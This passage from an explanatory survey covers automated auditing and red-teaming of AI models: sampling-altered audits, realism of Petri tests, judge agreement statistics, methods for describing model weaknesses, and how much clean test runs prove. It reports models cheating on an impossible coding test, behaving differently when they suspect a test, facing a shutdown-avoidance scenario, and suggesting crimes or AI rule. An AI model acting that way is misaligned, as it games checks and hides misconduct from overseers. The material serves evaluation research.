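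BLOOM-WILT scored higher than the basic auditor in 30 of 32 combinations of four small models and eight behaviours. The table shows one combination, encouragement of self-harm by Qwen3.5-4B, with equal computing time for each method. The behaviour score is the judge's average rating of how strongly the behaviour appears. The last column gives the average probability that the unaltered model assigned to each word of its replies.

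| Method | Behaviour score | Average probability per word |
|---|---|---|
| Best of several ordinary conversations | 51.0% | 51.1% |
| Revised strategy only | 66.2% | 51.4% |
| Altered sampling only | 99.5% | 54.4% |
| Both | 100% | 56.0% |

Nearly all of the gain comes from the altered sampling. This would matter less if the method only produced replies that the model would have given anyway. Its developers take the average probability per word, in the last column, as evidence that it does, but a reply can have a high average and still be unlikely as a whole. Suppose a model starts its reply with a refusal 99.99% of the time. In the remaining 0.01%, it agrees to help and writes 199 more words, each with a probability of 90%. The average over the 200 words is about 90%, but the model agrees to help only once in 10,000 replies.

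The floor excludes single choices as unlikely as that one, but a series of moderately unlikely choices can have the same effect. Six choices with a probability of 5% each have a combined probability of about one in 64 million. Multiplying the probabilities of all the words in a reply doesn't show how likely the behaviour is, because any particular long reply is extremely improbable, even a harmless one. The behaviour's likelihood is the total probability of all the replies that show it.

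A tester can estimate how often the unaltered model fails by sending it the same messages many times and counting the bad replies, as Chowdhury and colleagues did. In a conversation of several turns, the tester has to start from the first message, because the altered early replies influence the later ones. A BLOOM-WILT transcript alone shows what the model writes under altered sampling, but not how often the unaltered model would do the same.

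### Targets that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it does in ordinary use. Petri's auditor has to invent the tested model's surroundings, and an implausible file or email can reveal the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score in Petri's first trial, just ahead of GPT-5, but it often speculated that it was being tested, which makes the comparison hard to interpret.

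A model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning, so counting mentions can miss cases. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, instead measured how easily a model can tell audits from real use. A judge model sees one transcript of each kind and has to identify the real one. The *realism win rate* is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the audit by mistake, which would be 50% if it could only guess.

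The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on programming tasks with a test that no correct program could pass, and told it not to change the test. The realism win rate was 4.6% when the auditor invented everything and 32.8% when it could use real system prompts, tool definitions and code. The rate at which the model cheated did not change significantly. This is some evidence that the model had not been cheating much less because it recognised the test, but the judge still identified the audit about two times in three. The researchers also point out that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain that nobody is testing it.

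Realistic details help less if the situation itself is suspicious. In one scenario, a model learned that it was about to be shut down and had a chance to prevent it. Even with the real materials, the realism win rate was close to zero. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15.0%, and adding the materials then raised it only to 19.3%.

Petri 2.0 added a program that checks each of the auditor's actions and requests a rewrite if one looks implausible. Anthropic also revised the seed instructions. Together, the two changes cut the rate of test awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3%. Most models misbehaved about as often as before, but several took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative. The transcripts suggested that this was because some models missed the opportunities for misbehaviour, which were hidden among ordinary material in the revised scenarios. A lower score after such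 a change may therefore not mean that the model is safer.

In a later technique, critique refinement, the target model criticises the auditor's next message before the audit continues and chooses the most realistic version. This roughly tripled the realism win rate for three of the four models tested, although the rate stayed below 50%. Worrying behaviour increased slightly in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 and decreased slightly in GPT-5.5. Test awareness may therefore hide some bad behaviour in certain models, but testers have no standard correction to apply to every score.

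Models also sometimes mistake real use for a test. Kissane and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 harmful requests that real users had sent to a chatbot, and about 1% of the replies mentioned a possible test. So even a perfectly realistic audit would not remove all signs of test awareness. Petri's newer add-on, Dish, is meant to match real conditions more closely by running the target with its real system prompt and the software that normally surrounds it.

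### Judges that agree too easily

These programs produce far more transcripts than people can read, so a model usually decides which ones count as failures. Testers often check such judges by measuring how often two of them agree. But if nearly every output is a failure, two judges can agree most of the time just by calling almost everything a failure. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (P<sub>o</sub> − P<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − P<sub>e</sub>)

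P<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement, and P<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected if each judge chose verdicts at random but kept its usual share of each. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The table gives invented counts for two judges that each read 100 responses.

| | Mostly failures | Half failures |
|---|---|---|
| Both judges find a failure | 90 | 45 |
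| Only the first does | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second does | 5 | 5 |
| Neither does | 0 | 45 |
| Observed agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 90.5% | 50% |
| κ | −0.05 | 0.80 |

In the first column, the judges never agree that a response is acceptable. Khandelwal found the same pattern in AdversaBench, which alters test prompts until a small Llama model fails. Pairs of judges agreed on 80% to 87% of the responses, but κ was between −0.11 and −0.05. The paper reports 45 responses, but its agreement rates, κ values and each judge's pass count are consistent only if there were 30. In that case, no two judges passed the same response.

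This doesn't prove that the judges were bad, because the comparison contained few acceptable responses for them to recognise. Every response came from a prompt on which the program had confirmed a failure. To find out whether the judges can recognise acceptable responses, a tester would need to include some that people have independently labelled as acceptable.

The same problem arises when failures are rare. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compared eight automatic judges with one researcher's labels for 1,040 responses, 48 of which the researcher had marked as successful attacks. OpenAI's moderation tool matched the researcher's labels on 92% of the responses but missed 35 of the 48 successes, and its κ was only 0.21. The best judge, a model given written criteria, had a κ of 0.81. Another researcher might have labelled some responses differently.

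The choice of judge also affected which model looked weaker. By the researcher's labels, the attack succeeded about equally often against two Llama models, on 4.2% and 5.0% of requests. The rates were 3.5% and 7.7% with the moderation tool, partly because it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. With another judge, they were 4.4% and 1.9%, which reversed the order, though that difference could be due to chance. Wan and colleagues recommend checking a judge against a small set of human labels and repeating important comparisons with a second judge. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic used three judges from different companies.

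The judge's errors matter more in a search, because the search can learn to produce exactly the outputs that the judge gets wrong. In an early version of Chowdhury and colleagues' tests, the judge counted advice to put ice on the skin as encouraging self-harm. The researchers then had people label transcripts from the search, and a language model revised the judge's instructions wherever the judge disagreed with those labels. They repeated this until the judge's labels consistently matched the human ones. Checking the judge only on ordinary conversations could easily have missed the ice example, because the search favored replies that the judge would count.

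## Turning single failures into a description of a weakness

An automated search can leave a maintainer with thousands of failing inputs, but the list doesn't show which other inputs will fail. In ordinary software, one wrong output is a bug that may be worth fixing on its own. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) points out that engineers expect some mistakes from a learned model and judge it by its accuracy over many inputs, so a single mistake matters mainly as a clue to a wider problem.

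### Three tests of a description

A useful description of a weakness passes three tests:

- New inputs that fit the description fail often.
- Similar inputs that do not fit it fail much less often.
- A reader can act on it.

Suppose the heating company's engineer has 30 urgent messages that the model misfiled as routine. One reads, "Sorry to bother you, there's a little water under the boiler, no rush." The company's rule is that every leak is urgent, however relaxed the customer is. She writes three descriptions of what the 30 messages have in common. For each description, she collects 200 new urgent messages that fit it and 200 similar urgent messages that don't.

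| Description | Misfiled among 200 that fit | Misfiled among 200 that don't fit |
|---|---|---|
| The message is polite | 22 (11%) | 8 (4%) of blunt messages |
| The message reports water under the boiler and ends with "no rush" | 164 (82%) | 150 (75%) of messages about other leaks that can wait |
| The message reports a leak and says that it can wait | 156 (78%) | 6 (3%) of messages about leaks that don't say this |

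Politeness is too broad a description of the weakness, because the model files 89% of the polite messages correctly and extra training on them would mostly cover what it can already do. The description of water under the boiler has the highest failure rate of the three, but it is too narrow, since similar messages that it excludes fail almost as often. If 15 customers a day report a leak that they say can wait, perhaps one of them uses those words, and a fix aimed at that message would miss the other 14.

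The last description is about right, and the engineer can act on it. She could add a rule that sends every message about a leak to the urgent queue, or write new training examples in which customers play down a leak. A clustering program might instead report that messages close to number 4,117 on its internal map fail 80% of the time. That could be true of new messages too, but nobody would know what rule to add or what examples to write.

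Collecting inputs that fit a description can be difficult. Yang and colleagues give the example of a classifier that seems to label harmless comments about Muslims as toxic. A search for "Muslim" or "Islam" misses relevant comments that mention only Saudi Arabia or Turkey. Their program, SemSlicer, has a language model read every comment in a dataset and decide whether it fits the description. When they examined 20 popular projects on a site where people share model evaluations, almost all the groups of inputs came from existing labels or simple computations such as text length. Such groups are easy to produce, but they can't capture a weakness that depends on what a text means.

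### Naming the pattern in pairs of inputs

MultiMon, an early program that automatically writes descriptions of weaknesses, looks for failures in CLIP. Many image generators use CLIP's text encoder to turn a sentence into a list of numbers before drawing. If "a table with a few cups" and "a table with many cups" produce nearly the same numbers, the generator will draw nearly the same picture for both, and at least one will be wrong. Looking for such pairs is metamorphic testing with a relation that requires the outputs to differ.

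*Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models* (Tong, Jones and Steinhardt, 2023) describes a program that works in three steps. It first compares all pairs of sentences in a large collection and keeps the 150 that CLIP encodes most similarly, provided that a second language encoder gives them dissimilar encodings. It then gives GPT-4 these pairs and asks what general kinds of failure they illustrate. Finally, GPT-4 writes new pairs from each description, and the program checks whether CLIP encodes those too similarly as well. Finding the failures takes little computation because the program never generates an image.

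GPT-4 named 14 systematic failures from two collections of sentences, including failures to encode negation, numerical differences, and spatial relations. To test the descriptions, the researchers generated 82 new pairs of sentences from each one. A pair counted as a failure if CLIP's similarity score was above 0.88, a level at which the resulting pictures tend to look the same. At least half of the new pairs failed for 12 of the 14 descriptions, and at least three-quarters failed for seven. People also checked pictures from five image generators, which made errors on 80.0% of MultiMon's pairs and 20.5% of a baseline's.

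The descriptions depended on the failures that the program had found, not just on information GPT-4 already had about these weaknesses. When the researchers asked the language models for descriptions without showing them any pairs, the models named only two of the 14 weaknesses, and only 29.3% of the new pairs failed on average.

The weaknesses found also depended on which text collection was searched. Only the search of photo captions showed that CLIP confuses past, present and future, and only the search of the other collection showed its problem with numbers. The share of new pairs that fail is an incomplete measure of a description's quality, because a description that is too narrow can score very well.

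### Searching for categories of request

MultiMon collects failures and then looks for a pattern, while abstractive red-teaming searches directly for a description of inputs that cause failures. Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* to find ordinary requests that lead a chatbot to break its developer's principles. A fixed set of test prompts is too small to catch rare failures, and a prompt tuned word by word by a program may never occur in real use. The method therefore searches for categories such as "The query is in Chinese. The query asks about family roles." Petri and Bloom also work from short descriptions, but a person has to supply them.

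The method has four parts:

- The *category generator* writes categories typical of real requests. The researchers collected 1.4 million public queries and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet list ten attributes of each, covering its tone, style, content and format. They then trained a small language model on combinations of one to four attributes.
- The *query generator* writes a realistic query for a given category. It learned from the same data.
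- The *violation score* measures how badly a reply breaks one principle.
- The *filter* measures how openly a query asks for bad behaviour. If a query asks too openly, its reply gets the lowest possible score.

The model that gives the violation score learned from comparisons. GPT-4.1 Mini read two queries with their replies and chose the one that broke the principle more. If the two have scores r<sub>1</sub> and r<sub>2</sub>, then

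P(the first is worse) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(r<sub>1</sub> − r<sub>2</sub>)</sup>)

A two-point lead means an 88% chance of being judged worse. The scores are therefore not failure rates, and scores for different principles can't be compared.

To score a category, the program generates 16 queries, gets one reply to each and averages the 16 violation scores. In a smaller example, three people ask for help with a wireless network. One reply suggests asking the airport's staff and scores 0.3. The other two suggest breaking into the network and score 6.4 and 5.8, so the category scores 4.2.

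Rahn and colleagues search for high-scoring categories in two ways. The first, *category-level reinforcement learning*, trains the category generator. The program draws two categories, scores both, and makes the generator more likely to write the higher-scoring one and less likely to write the other. This training doesn't change the query generator, so the queries still resemble real ones.

*Query-category iteration* searches for queries without changing any model. It keeps a pool of the five highest-scoring queries found so far, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lists the attributes they share. The program then writes new queries from various subsets of those attributes, adds some from random categories, and keeps the five best overall. The search therefore includes a rough comparison with inputs outside the category. Suppose the shared attributes are "in Chinese", "about the future" and "asks for a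 list". If queries that are not in Chinese score just as highly, some of them will enter the pool, and "in Chinese" will tend to disappear from the next description.

### What the category search found

The researchers tested seven models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 30B, GPT-4.1 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1. They used 12 principles from Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, such as not being sexist and not supporting illegal behaviour. On four of the models, they compared both searches with random sampling from the category generator. Each search could send up to 102,400 queries to the target model. The table gives the best category's score for two of the models, averaged over three runs.

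| Target and principle | Random sampling | Reinforcement learning | Query-category iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no advocacy of AI supremacy | 2.87 | 11.7 | 10.9 |
| Llama, no support for illegal acts | −2.25 | 3.21 | 1.58 |
| Llama, no religious discrimination | −0.90 | 4.84 | 5.32 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, no advocacy of AI supremacy | 1.46 | 10.9 | 10.1 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, no support for illegal acts | −1.63 | 2.40 | 2.13 |
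| GPT-4.1 Mini, no religious discrimination | −1.71 | 2.57 | 2.82 |

Both searches beat random sampling in every comparison. Reinforcement learning usually ended slightly ahead, while query-category iteration made faster progress when queries were limited.

But these comparisons left out the filter, so a search could score well by finding people who openly ask for bad behaviour. For the principle against abusing the user, reinforcement learning's best category for GPT-4.1 Mini had more than ten attributes, including explicit instructions to be rude and aggressive. The table shows that the searches are good at raising the score, but it doesn't show how much faster they find failures on innocent requests.

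With the filter on, the searches found such failures. Claude Sonnet 4 offered sexist stereotypes when asked for funny names for women's courses. Claude Opus 4.1 often suggested serious crimes, such as insurance fraud, when asked for business ideas in the unofficial but legal grey market for cars.

Some failures depended on a combination of language, format and topic. Llama was far more likely to predict that AI would rule over humanity when a query about the future of technology was in Chinese and asked for a sequential list. A tester who varied only the topic could easily miss this. Rahn and colleagues guess that training on separate collections of examples teaches models accidental associations between features like these.

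The researchers also tested whether each attribute in a category matters. One category for Claude 3.5 Haiku contained queries in Russian that asked for a set number of drawbacks of Paris, based on tourists' complaints. The model described migrants as a problem in 29.2% of its replies. The researchers tried five changes to each of the four attributes, such as Polish for Russian or Rome for Paris, and every change lowered the rate. This supports the description, but the size of each drop also matters. If the model still failed 25% of the time when asked in Polish, a description limited to Russian would be too narrow.

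Adding attributes often raises the score, and reinforcement learning tends to keep adding them, but each added attribute makes the category rarer. The search score would favour a category that fails half of the time and makes up one query in a million over one that fails 1% of the time and makes up 1% of queries. The first causes one failure in two million queries, and the second causes 200 times as many.

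Some of the judge's decisions are also debatable. When users asked in Chinese for a casual essay about the Spring Festival, Claude Sonnet 4 often reminisced about a childhood in China. This counts as a failure under the principle that the assistant should not imply it has a life history. But someone who asks for a casual essay may well want it in the first person.

### Dividing the search between new topics and known failures

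ProbeLLM, whose definition of a failure mode includes a shared cause, searches for questions with checkable answers. It starts from existing exam questions and has a language model write more, using web search and a Python interpreter to help verify the answers. Huang and colleagues divide its budget between *macro* and *micro* search. Macro search groups the questions asked so far, shows the language model one typical question from each group and asks for a new topic. Micro search stays on one topic and changes details, such as the names in a question.

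The program uses Monte Carlo tree search to choose both the kind of search and the question to build on. It uses the same formula as the aircraft tests, but replaces the average reward with the model's failure rate on new questions written from an earlier one. Suppose the formula's constant is 1 and the program has made 12 attempts from the question one level up. A question with six failures in ten attempts scores 0.60 + 0.50 = 1.10, and one with one failure in two attempts scores 0.50 + 1.11 = 1.61. The program chooses the second question, which scores higher because it has had fewer attempts.

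After the search, GPT-5.2 describes how each wrong answer differs from the right one. A clustering program then groups failures that have both similar questions and similar errors, because comparing only the questions would group them by subject. A language model writes a description of each group from a few typical failures, failures at the group's edge, and the nearest questions that the target answered correctly.

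The clustering program leaves out failures that don't belong to any dense group, so those failures get no description. For the five models with published figures, it left out between 31.7% and 50.5% of failures. For Llama 3.1 8B, the method produced 19 groups averaging about 13 failures each, whereas failures on the original exam questions formed four groups averaging 60. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence of finer detail, but several of the smaller groups could also be pieces of one weakness.

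They checked whether the groups depend on the clustering settings. Pairs of failures that shared a group under at least one setting did so under 55% to 82% of the settings on average, depending on the target. Many groups therefore keep a core set of failures, while other failures join or leave as the settings change.

Human raters gave the descriptions high marks for being faithful, specific and useful, but these ratings don't show that a model will fail on new questions that fit a description. The cause of the failures is also unclear for some groups. One group for GPT-5.2 consisted of questions about hyperfine splitting, a specialised topic in spectroscopy. A maintainer can learn from this group which subject the model struggles with, but not what it does wrong.

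### Finding weak areas in ordinary test results

A maintainer who already has a model's answers to a large benchmark can look for weak areas without generating anything new. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to name the ability that each question tests, then groups similar abilities into a tree, with broad ones such as algebra near the top and narrower ones below. It produces a *weakness profile*, a list of abilities on which the model does badly. For example, GPT-4o mini correctly answered 75.1% of the questions about combinations and arrangements but only 49.1% of those about geometry that needs trigonometry.

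The program uses a statistical test to decide whether a group's accuracy is really below a chosen threshold. Suppose the threshold is 60% and the model gets 16 of 40 questions right. If its true accuracy were 60%, it would do that badly less than 1% of the time, so the group counts as weak. Four right answers out of ten is the same percentage, but a model with 60% accuracy would do that badly about 17% of the time.

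EvalTree also avoids overly broad descriptions by reporting a group only if the model is weak on every subgroup with enough questions. If a model does badly at algebra overall but well at basic arithmetic operations, the program looks further down the tree and may report abstract algebra instead.

Zeng and colleagues also require a profile to be comprehensive, since a list of accurate descriptions can still omit the worst weakness. Nobody knows all the weaknesses of a real model, so they tested comprehensiveness on simulated results for an imaginary model whose weaknesses they had chosen. They also used the profiles to guide training on mathematics problems. Training material aimed at the listed weaknesses raised accuracy 2.5 times as much as general mathematics material did, which is direct evidence that people can act on the descriptions.

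The program runs many statistical tests without correcting for their number, so some groups will look weak by chance. In *TIDE*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) checked how consistently such groups stay weak on questions that weren't used to find them. They took 3,000 questions from each of four benchmarks, built trees from half of them, and ranked the weak groups by severity on each half. A correlation of 1 between the two rankings means they match, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means they are reversed.

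Across five recent models, EvalTree's correlations ranged from −0.87 to 1.00. The models usually scored below their own averages on the groups EvalTree ranked weakest, but the order of those groups was often unreliable. TIDE's method had correlations between 0.70 and 1.00. It has a language model propose several ways to divide the questions, then chooses the division that best matches the models' actual scores. EvalTree groups questions only by the similarity of the abilities they test, and a model can be good at one of two similar abilities and bad at the other.

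Results from small groups of questions can mislead even with the better method. On one benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 77.8% on contract law and GPT-5.4 scored 88.9%. Those percentages would fit seven and eight correct answers out of nine, so the gap may be a single question.

### The smallest concept that fails

EvalTree starts with broad groups and divides them, while *FailureAtlas* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which tests image generators, starts with short prompts and makes them longer. It uses a vocabulary of 758 things to draw and 437 attributes, such as colours, materials and weather. The program first tests each thing alone, then with one attribute, then with two. It generates 25 images for each prompt, and a model that can read images checks whether they match the prompt. A prompt counts as a failure if fewer than 80% of the checks succeed.

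There are about 7.36 million possible prompts, far too many to test, so when a prompt fails, the program skips every longer prompt built from it. If the generator can't draw a dog, the program doesn't test a jumping dog. If the generator can draw a dog but not a jumping dog, then "jumping dog" is the smallest concept that fails, and the program doesn't need to report a jumping dog in the rain.

This pruning assumes that each added attribute makes a prompt harder. The researchers acknowledge exceptions, such as "a red strawberry", which can be easier than "a strawberry" because it is less ambiguous. They argue that the shorter prompt's failure is still informative, which is true, but "fails to draw strawberries" would be too broad a description if the generator draws red strawberries well. Such cases seem to be rare. In a sample of 1,000 of the smallest failing prompts for one generator, more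 than 98% of the longer prompts built from them also failed.

| Prompt | Stable Diffusion 1.5: failed / tested | SDXL Turbo: failed / tested |
|---|---|---|
| Thing alone | 162 / 758 | 91 / 758 |
| One attribute | 113,418 / 134,816 | 108,111 / 150,170 |
| Two attributes | 133,850 / 303,893 | 331,740 / 889,487 |

SDXL Turbo had more failures in total (439,942 against 247,430), even though at every prompt length it failed on a smaller share of the prompts tested. More of its short prompts succeeded, so the program went on to test many more long ones. Chen and colleagues therefore warn against comparing the totals.

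Each failing prompt is easy to understand, but a maintainer can't read 247,430 of them. The researchers compared the failures with the generator's training data to see which concepts were scarce. They note that scarcity is only a clue to what data to collect, and that adding more examples may not fully fix a failure.

*Revealing Interpretable Failure Modes of VLMs* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2026) searches for combinations of concepts, such as bad weather and a nearby pedestrian, in which a model that reads images consistently goes wrong. In driving scenes, models often failed to account for major obstructions and recommended actions that would have caused a crash in simulation. A tester can check such a combination directly by setting up new scenes that contain it.

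### Whether people draw the right conclusions

Many tools collect failures that look alike and leave the maintainer to decide what they have in common. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people describe such groups correctly.

Researchers trained a model to detect objects in photographs and chose five kinds of object: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. Two grouping programs, Domino and PlaneSpot, each produced 20 groups of photographs on which the model made many errors. For comparison, the researchers made another 20 groups from randomly chosen model errors. Fifteen computer science students with some experience of machine learning each saw 12 groups, with up to 20 photographs from each. For every group, the students described where they thought the model did badly and marked the photographs that fitted their description.

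The researchers then tried to check each of the 180 descriptions against a new sample of photographs that fitted it, and found enough photographs to check 136. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those photographs was at least 20 percentage points below its overall accuracy for that kind of object.

| Source of the group | Correct descriptions | Average number of photographs that fitted, out of 20 |
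|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. Participants found the groups from both programs easier to describe than random errors, but about half of their descriptions of PlaneSpot's groups were wrong.

Participants' descriptions were no more likely to be correct when they fitted most of the photographs in a group. Those that matched at least 15 of the 20 photographs were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of groups from the two programs. Earlier researchers had often judged such tools by whether people could find a description that fitted most of a group, and this result suggests that they were measuring the wrong thing.

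A coherent group of failures can mislead. Suppose the model misses the train in 25% of all photographs of trains, and also in 25% of the 400 that show snow. A program that looks for similar errors can easily pick 20 of the 100 snowy trains that the model missed, and anyone who sees those 20 will conclude that snow is the problem. The 300 snowy trains that the model detected would show otherwise, but they are not in the group. A company that believed the description might spend money on snowy photographs that it doesn't need.

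People also disagreed about how to describe the groups. Three participants described each group. Their descriptions were all equivalent for only 25% of the groups from the two programs, and all different for 30%.

The study was small and tested students on a single image model, so the percentages may not apply to professional testers or to language models. Several participants said they wanted to see more than the 20 photographs in the group, and one wanted to retrieve others from the dataset to check a description. Johnson and colleagues suggest that tools should allow this and also look for examples that contradict the user's description, such as the snowy trains that the model detected.

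## What one failure and a run without failures each prove

Suppose the heating company's engineer repairs the model to stop it from misfiling messages from customers who report a leak but say it can wait. She then draws 520 new messages of this kind at random, and the model files every one correctly. This result limits how high the failure rate is likely to be, but doesn't prove that the rate is zero.

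### The rule of three

If the model fails on a share p of such messages, it passes a randomly chosen one with probability 1 − p, and it passes n independent ones with probability

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

A model that fails on 1% of messages would pass all 520 only 0.5% of the time, while one that fails on 0.1% would pass them all 59% of the time (0.999<sup>520</sup>). Passing all 520 is therefore strong evidence against a failure rate of 1% but very weak evidence against a rate of 0.1%.

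To get an upper bound, the engineer looks for the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. For 520 tests the bound is 0.57%, or about one message in 174. Statisticians call this approximation the *rule of three*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. Drug-safety specialists apply it to side effects that never appeared in trials, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. The rule slightly overestimates the bound for small samples. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports no false detections among 20 components, for which the exact bound is 13.9%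 and the rule gives 15%.

The 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, a run of this length would produce at least one failure at least 95% of the time. The true rate may be far below the bound, and *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) warns that relying on such bounds later can lead to bad decisions. Suppose the engineer tests one repair on 100 messages and another on 1,000, and neither fails. The bounds are 3% and 0.3%, but she has no reason to think the first repair is ten times worse.

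Bounds on many kinds of failure need a further correction, as *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) explains. Suppose a company tests 20 kinds of harm with 520 separate prompts each, and the true rate of every kind is 0.6%. Each test has a 4.4% chance of finding no failures, so on average about one of the 20 tests will find none and give a bound of 0.57%, which is too low. A simple correction divides the 5% allowed chance of error by 20, which raises the bound for each kind to about 1.15%.

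### When a clean run is strong evidence

A bound limits one rate, but a maintainer often wants to know which of two rates is more plausible. The *likelihood ratio* measures how far a result should shift that judgement:

Λ = P(result if the model is worse) / P(result if the model is safer)

Multiplying the earlier odds by Λ gives the new odds. If the engineer thought the two possibilities equally likely and Λ is 0.25, the odds of the worse one become one to four, which is a probability of 20%.

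Kaur compares a failure rate p with half that rate, because a 50% reduction is the improvement that safety reports most often claim. For a clean run,

Λ = ((1 − p) / (1 − p/2))<sup>n</sup>

With 520 tests and p = 1%, Λ is 0.073, which moves the odds towards the safer model by a factor of about 14. With p = 0.1%, Λ is 0.77 and the factor is only 1.3. The table gives the number of clean, independent tests needed for larger shifts.

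| Shift towards the safer model | 1% against 0.5% | 0.1% against 0.05% | 0.01% against 0.005% | 0.001% against 0.0005% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| 10 times | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| 100 times | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

How far the odds must shift for a maintainer depends on how bad each mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the odds start even, the evidence has to shift them by a factor of 100. A test set of 520 prompts can't do that even at a failure rate of 1%, although it can shift the odds tenfold.

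Kaur assumes that nobody could practically run more than 100,000 independent tests. If so, a run without failures cannot even double the odds when the rate in question is below about one in 72,000. For rarer harms, a maintainer needs other kinds of evidence or a way to extrapolate beyond the tested sample. A stricter judge can also help, because it counts milder outputs as failures and so raises the measured rate.

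Detecting a difference between two models takes more tests than bounding the failure rate of one. A tester needs about 3,679 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. With 520 prompts, the chance is 22.6%.

### One failure in 520 tests

Now suppose that the model misfiles exactly one of the 520 messages. One failure is twice as likely at rate p as at p/2, but the 519 passes count in the other direction:

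Λ = 2 × ((1 − p) / (1 − p/2))<sup>519</sup>

The table applies Kaur's formulas to five pairs of rates.

| Rates compared | No failures in 520 | One failure in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 13.7 times towards the safer | 6.8 times towards the safer |
| 0.5% and 0.25% | 3.7 times towards the safer | 1.8 times towards the safer |
| 0.2% and 0.1% | 1.7 times towards the safer | 1.2 times towards the worse |
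| 0.1% and 0.05% | 1.3 times towards the safer | 1.5 times towards the worse |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 1.03 times towards the safer | 1.95 times towards the worse |

A model that fails 1% of the time should produce about five failures in 520 tests, and one that fails 0.5% of the time should produce two or three. A single failure is below both figures, so it fits the 0.5% rate better than the 1% rate.

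Kaur concludes that a clean run is stronger evidence than one failure whenever the higher of the two rates is above about 0.13%. This is correct as a comparison of strength, but the two results don't always conflict. In the first two rows of the table, both favour the safer model. A clean run is stronger evidence for safety than one failure is against it only when the higher rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%. At lower rates, the failure is the stronger evidence, though it can at most double the odds.

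Kaur separately assesses whether the model can fail at all by comparing a model that can produce the bad output with one that can't. If the checks on a reproduced failure would wrongly confirm it 1% of the time, a confirmed failure multiplies the odds that the model can fail by 100. A run without failures barely changes those odds, because a model that fails very rarely would probably pass too. So one confirmed failure in 520 can prove that failure is possible and also suggest that the rate is nearer 0.5% than 1%.

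### Campaigns that adapt to the model

These formulas assume independent tests. A red-teaming expert who sends 100 prompts, choosing each based on the earlier replies, hasn't run 100 independent tests. If the first idea was a bad one, the next 99 prompts may all have followed it. Kaur therefore counts the whole campaign as one trial. A second trial requires starting again with a different person or random seed and no shared notes.

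A single campaign can still be strong evidence. Let q<sub>1</sub> be the chance that it finds a failure if the model is worse, and q<sub>0</sub> the chance if the model is safer. If n separate campaigns find nothing, the likelihood ratio is

Λ = ((1 − q<sub>1</sub>) / (1 − q<sub>0</sub>))<sup>n</sup>

Kaur's invented examples show how much depends on the gap between the two chances:

| Success against the worse model | Success against the safer model | Campaigns without a failure | Shift towards the safer model |
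|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 1 | 9 times |
| 90% | 85% | 5 | 7.6 times |
| 90% | 90% | Any number | None |

If an attack has a 90% chance of succeeding on a bad model and a 10% chance on a good one, one unsuccessful campaign gives as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts from a fixed test set at a failure rate of 0.1%. But if an attack works equally well on good and bad models, neither its success nor its failure helps distinguish them, so a high success rate doesn't make an attack a good test.

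Testers can estimate q<sub>1</sub> by running the procedure on a model known to have the problem. One auditing agent described earlier found a planted problem in 13% of its attempts. Even if it never raised a false alarm, one attempt that found nothing would raise the odds that the model is acceptable by a factor of only 1.15 (1 / 0.87). Combining many runs raised its success rate to 42%, which would increase the factor to 1.7. Finding nothing is weaker evidence if the target behaves better because it recognises the test. Estimating q<sub>0</sub> is harder because it requires a model that testers already know to be acceptable.

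### When attack success rates are comparable

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give two conditions that together justify comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare (*conceptual coherence*), and each rate must measure its quantity accurately (*measurement validity*).

Published comparisons often fail the first condition because the attacks get different numbers of attempts. In one study of a Llama 2 model, an attack that varied the sampling settings succeeded on 89% of requests, and one that optimised extra text succeeded on 31%. But the first attack got 392 replies per request, and a request counted as a success if the reply that a scoring model ranked highest was harmful. The second attack got only one reply per request. If each reply has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance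 of at least one harmful reply in 392 is 98% (1 − 0.99<sup>392</sup>).

Chouldechova and colleagues also sent a smaller Llama 2 model 160 unaltered requests, 50 times each, with sampling set to be very random. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 published attacks had scored 88% on the same model, though a different judge assessed the replies. Much of the apparent success of such attacks may therefore come from repeated attempts.

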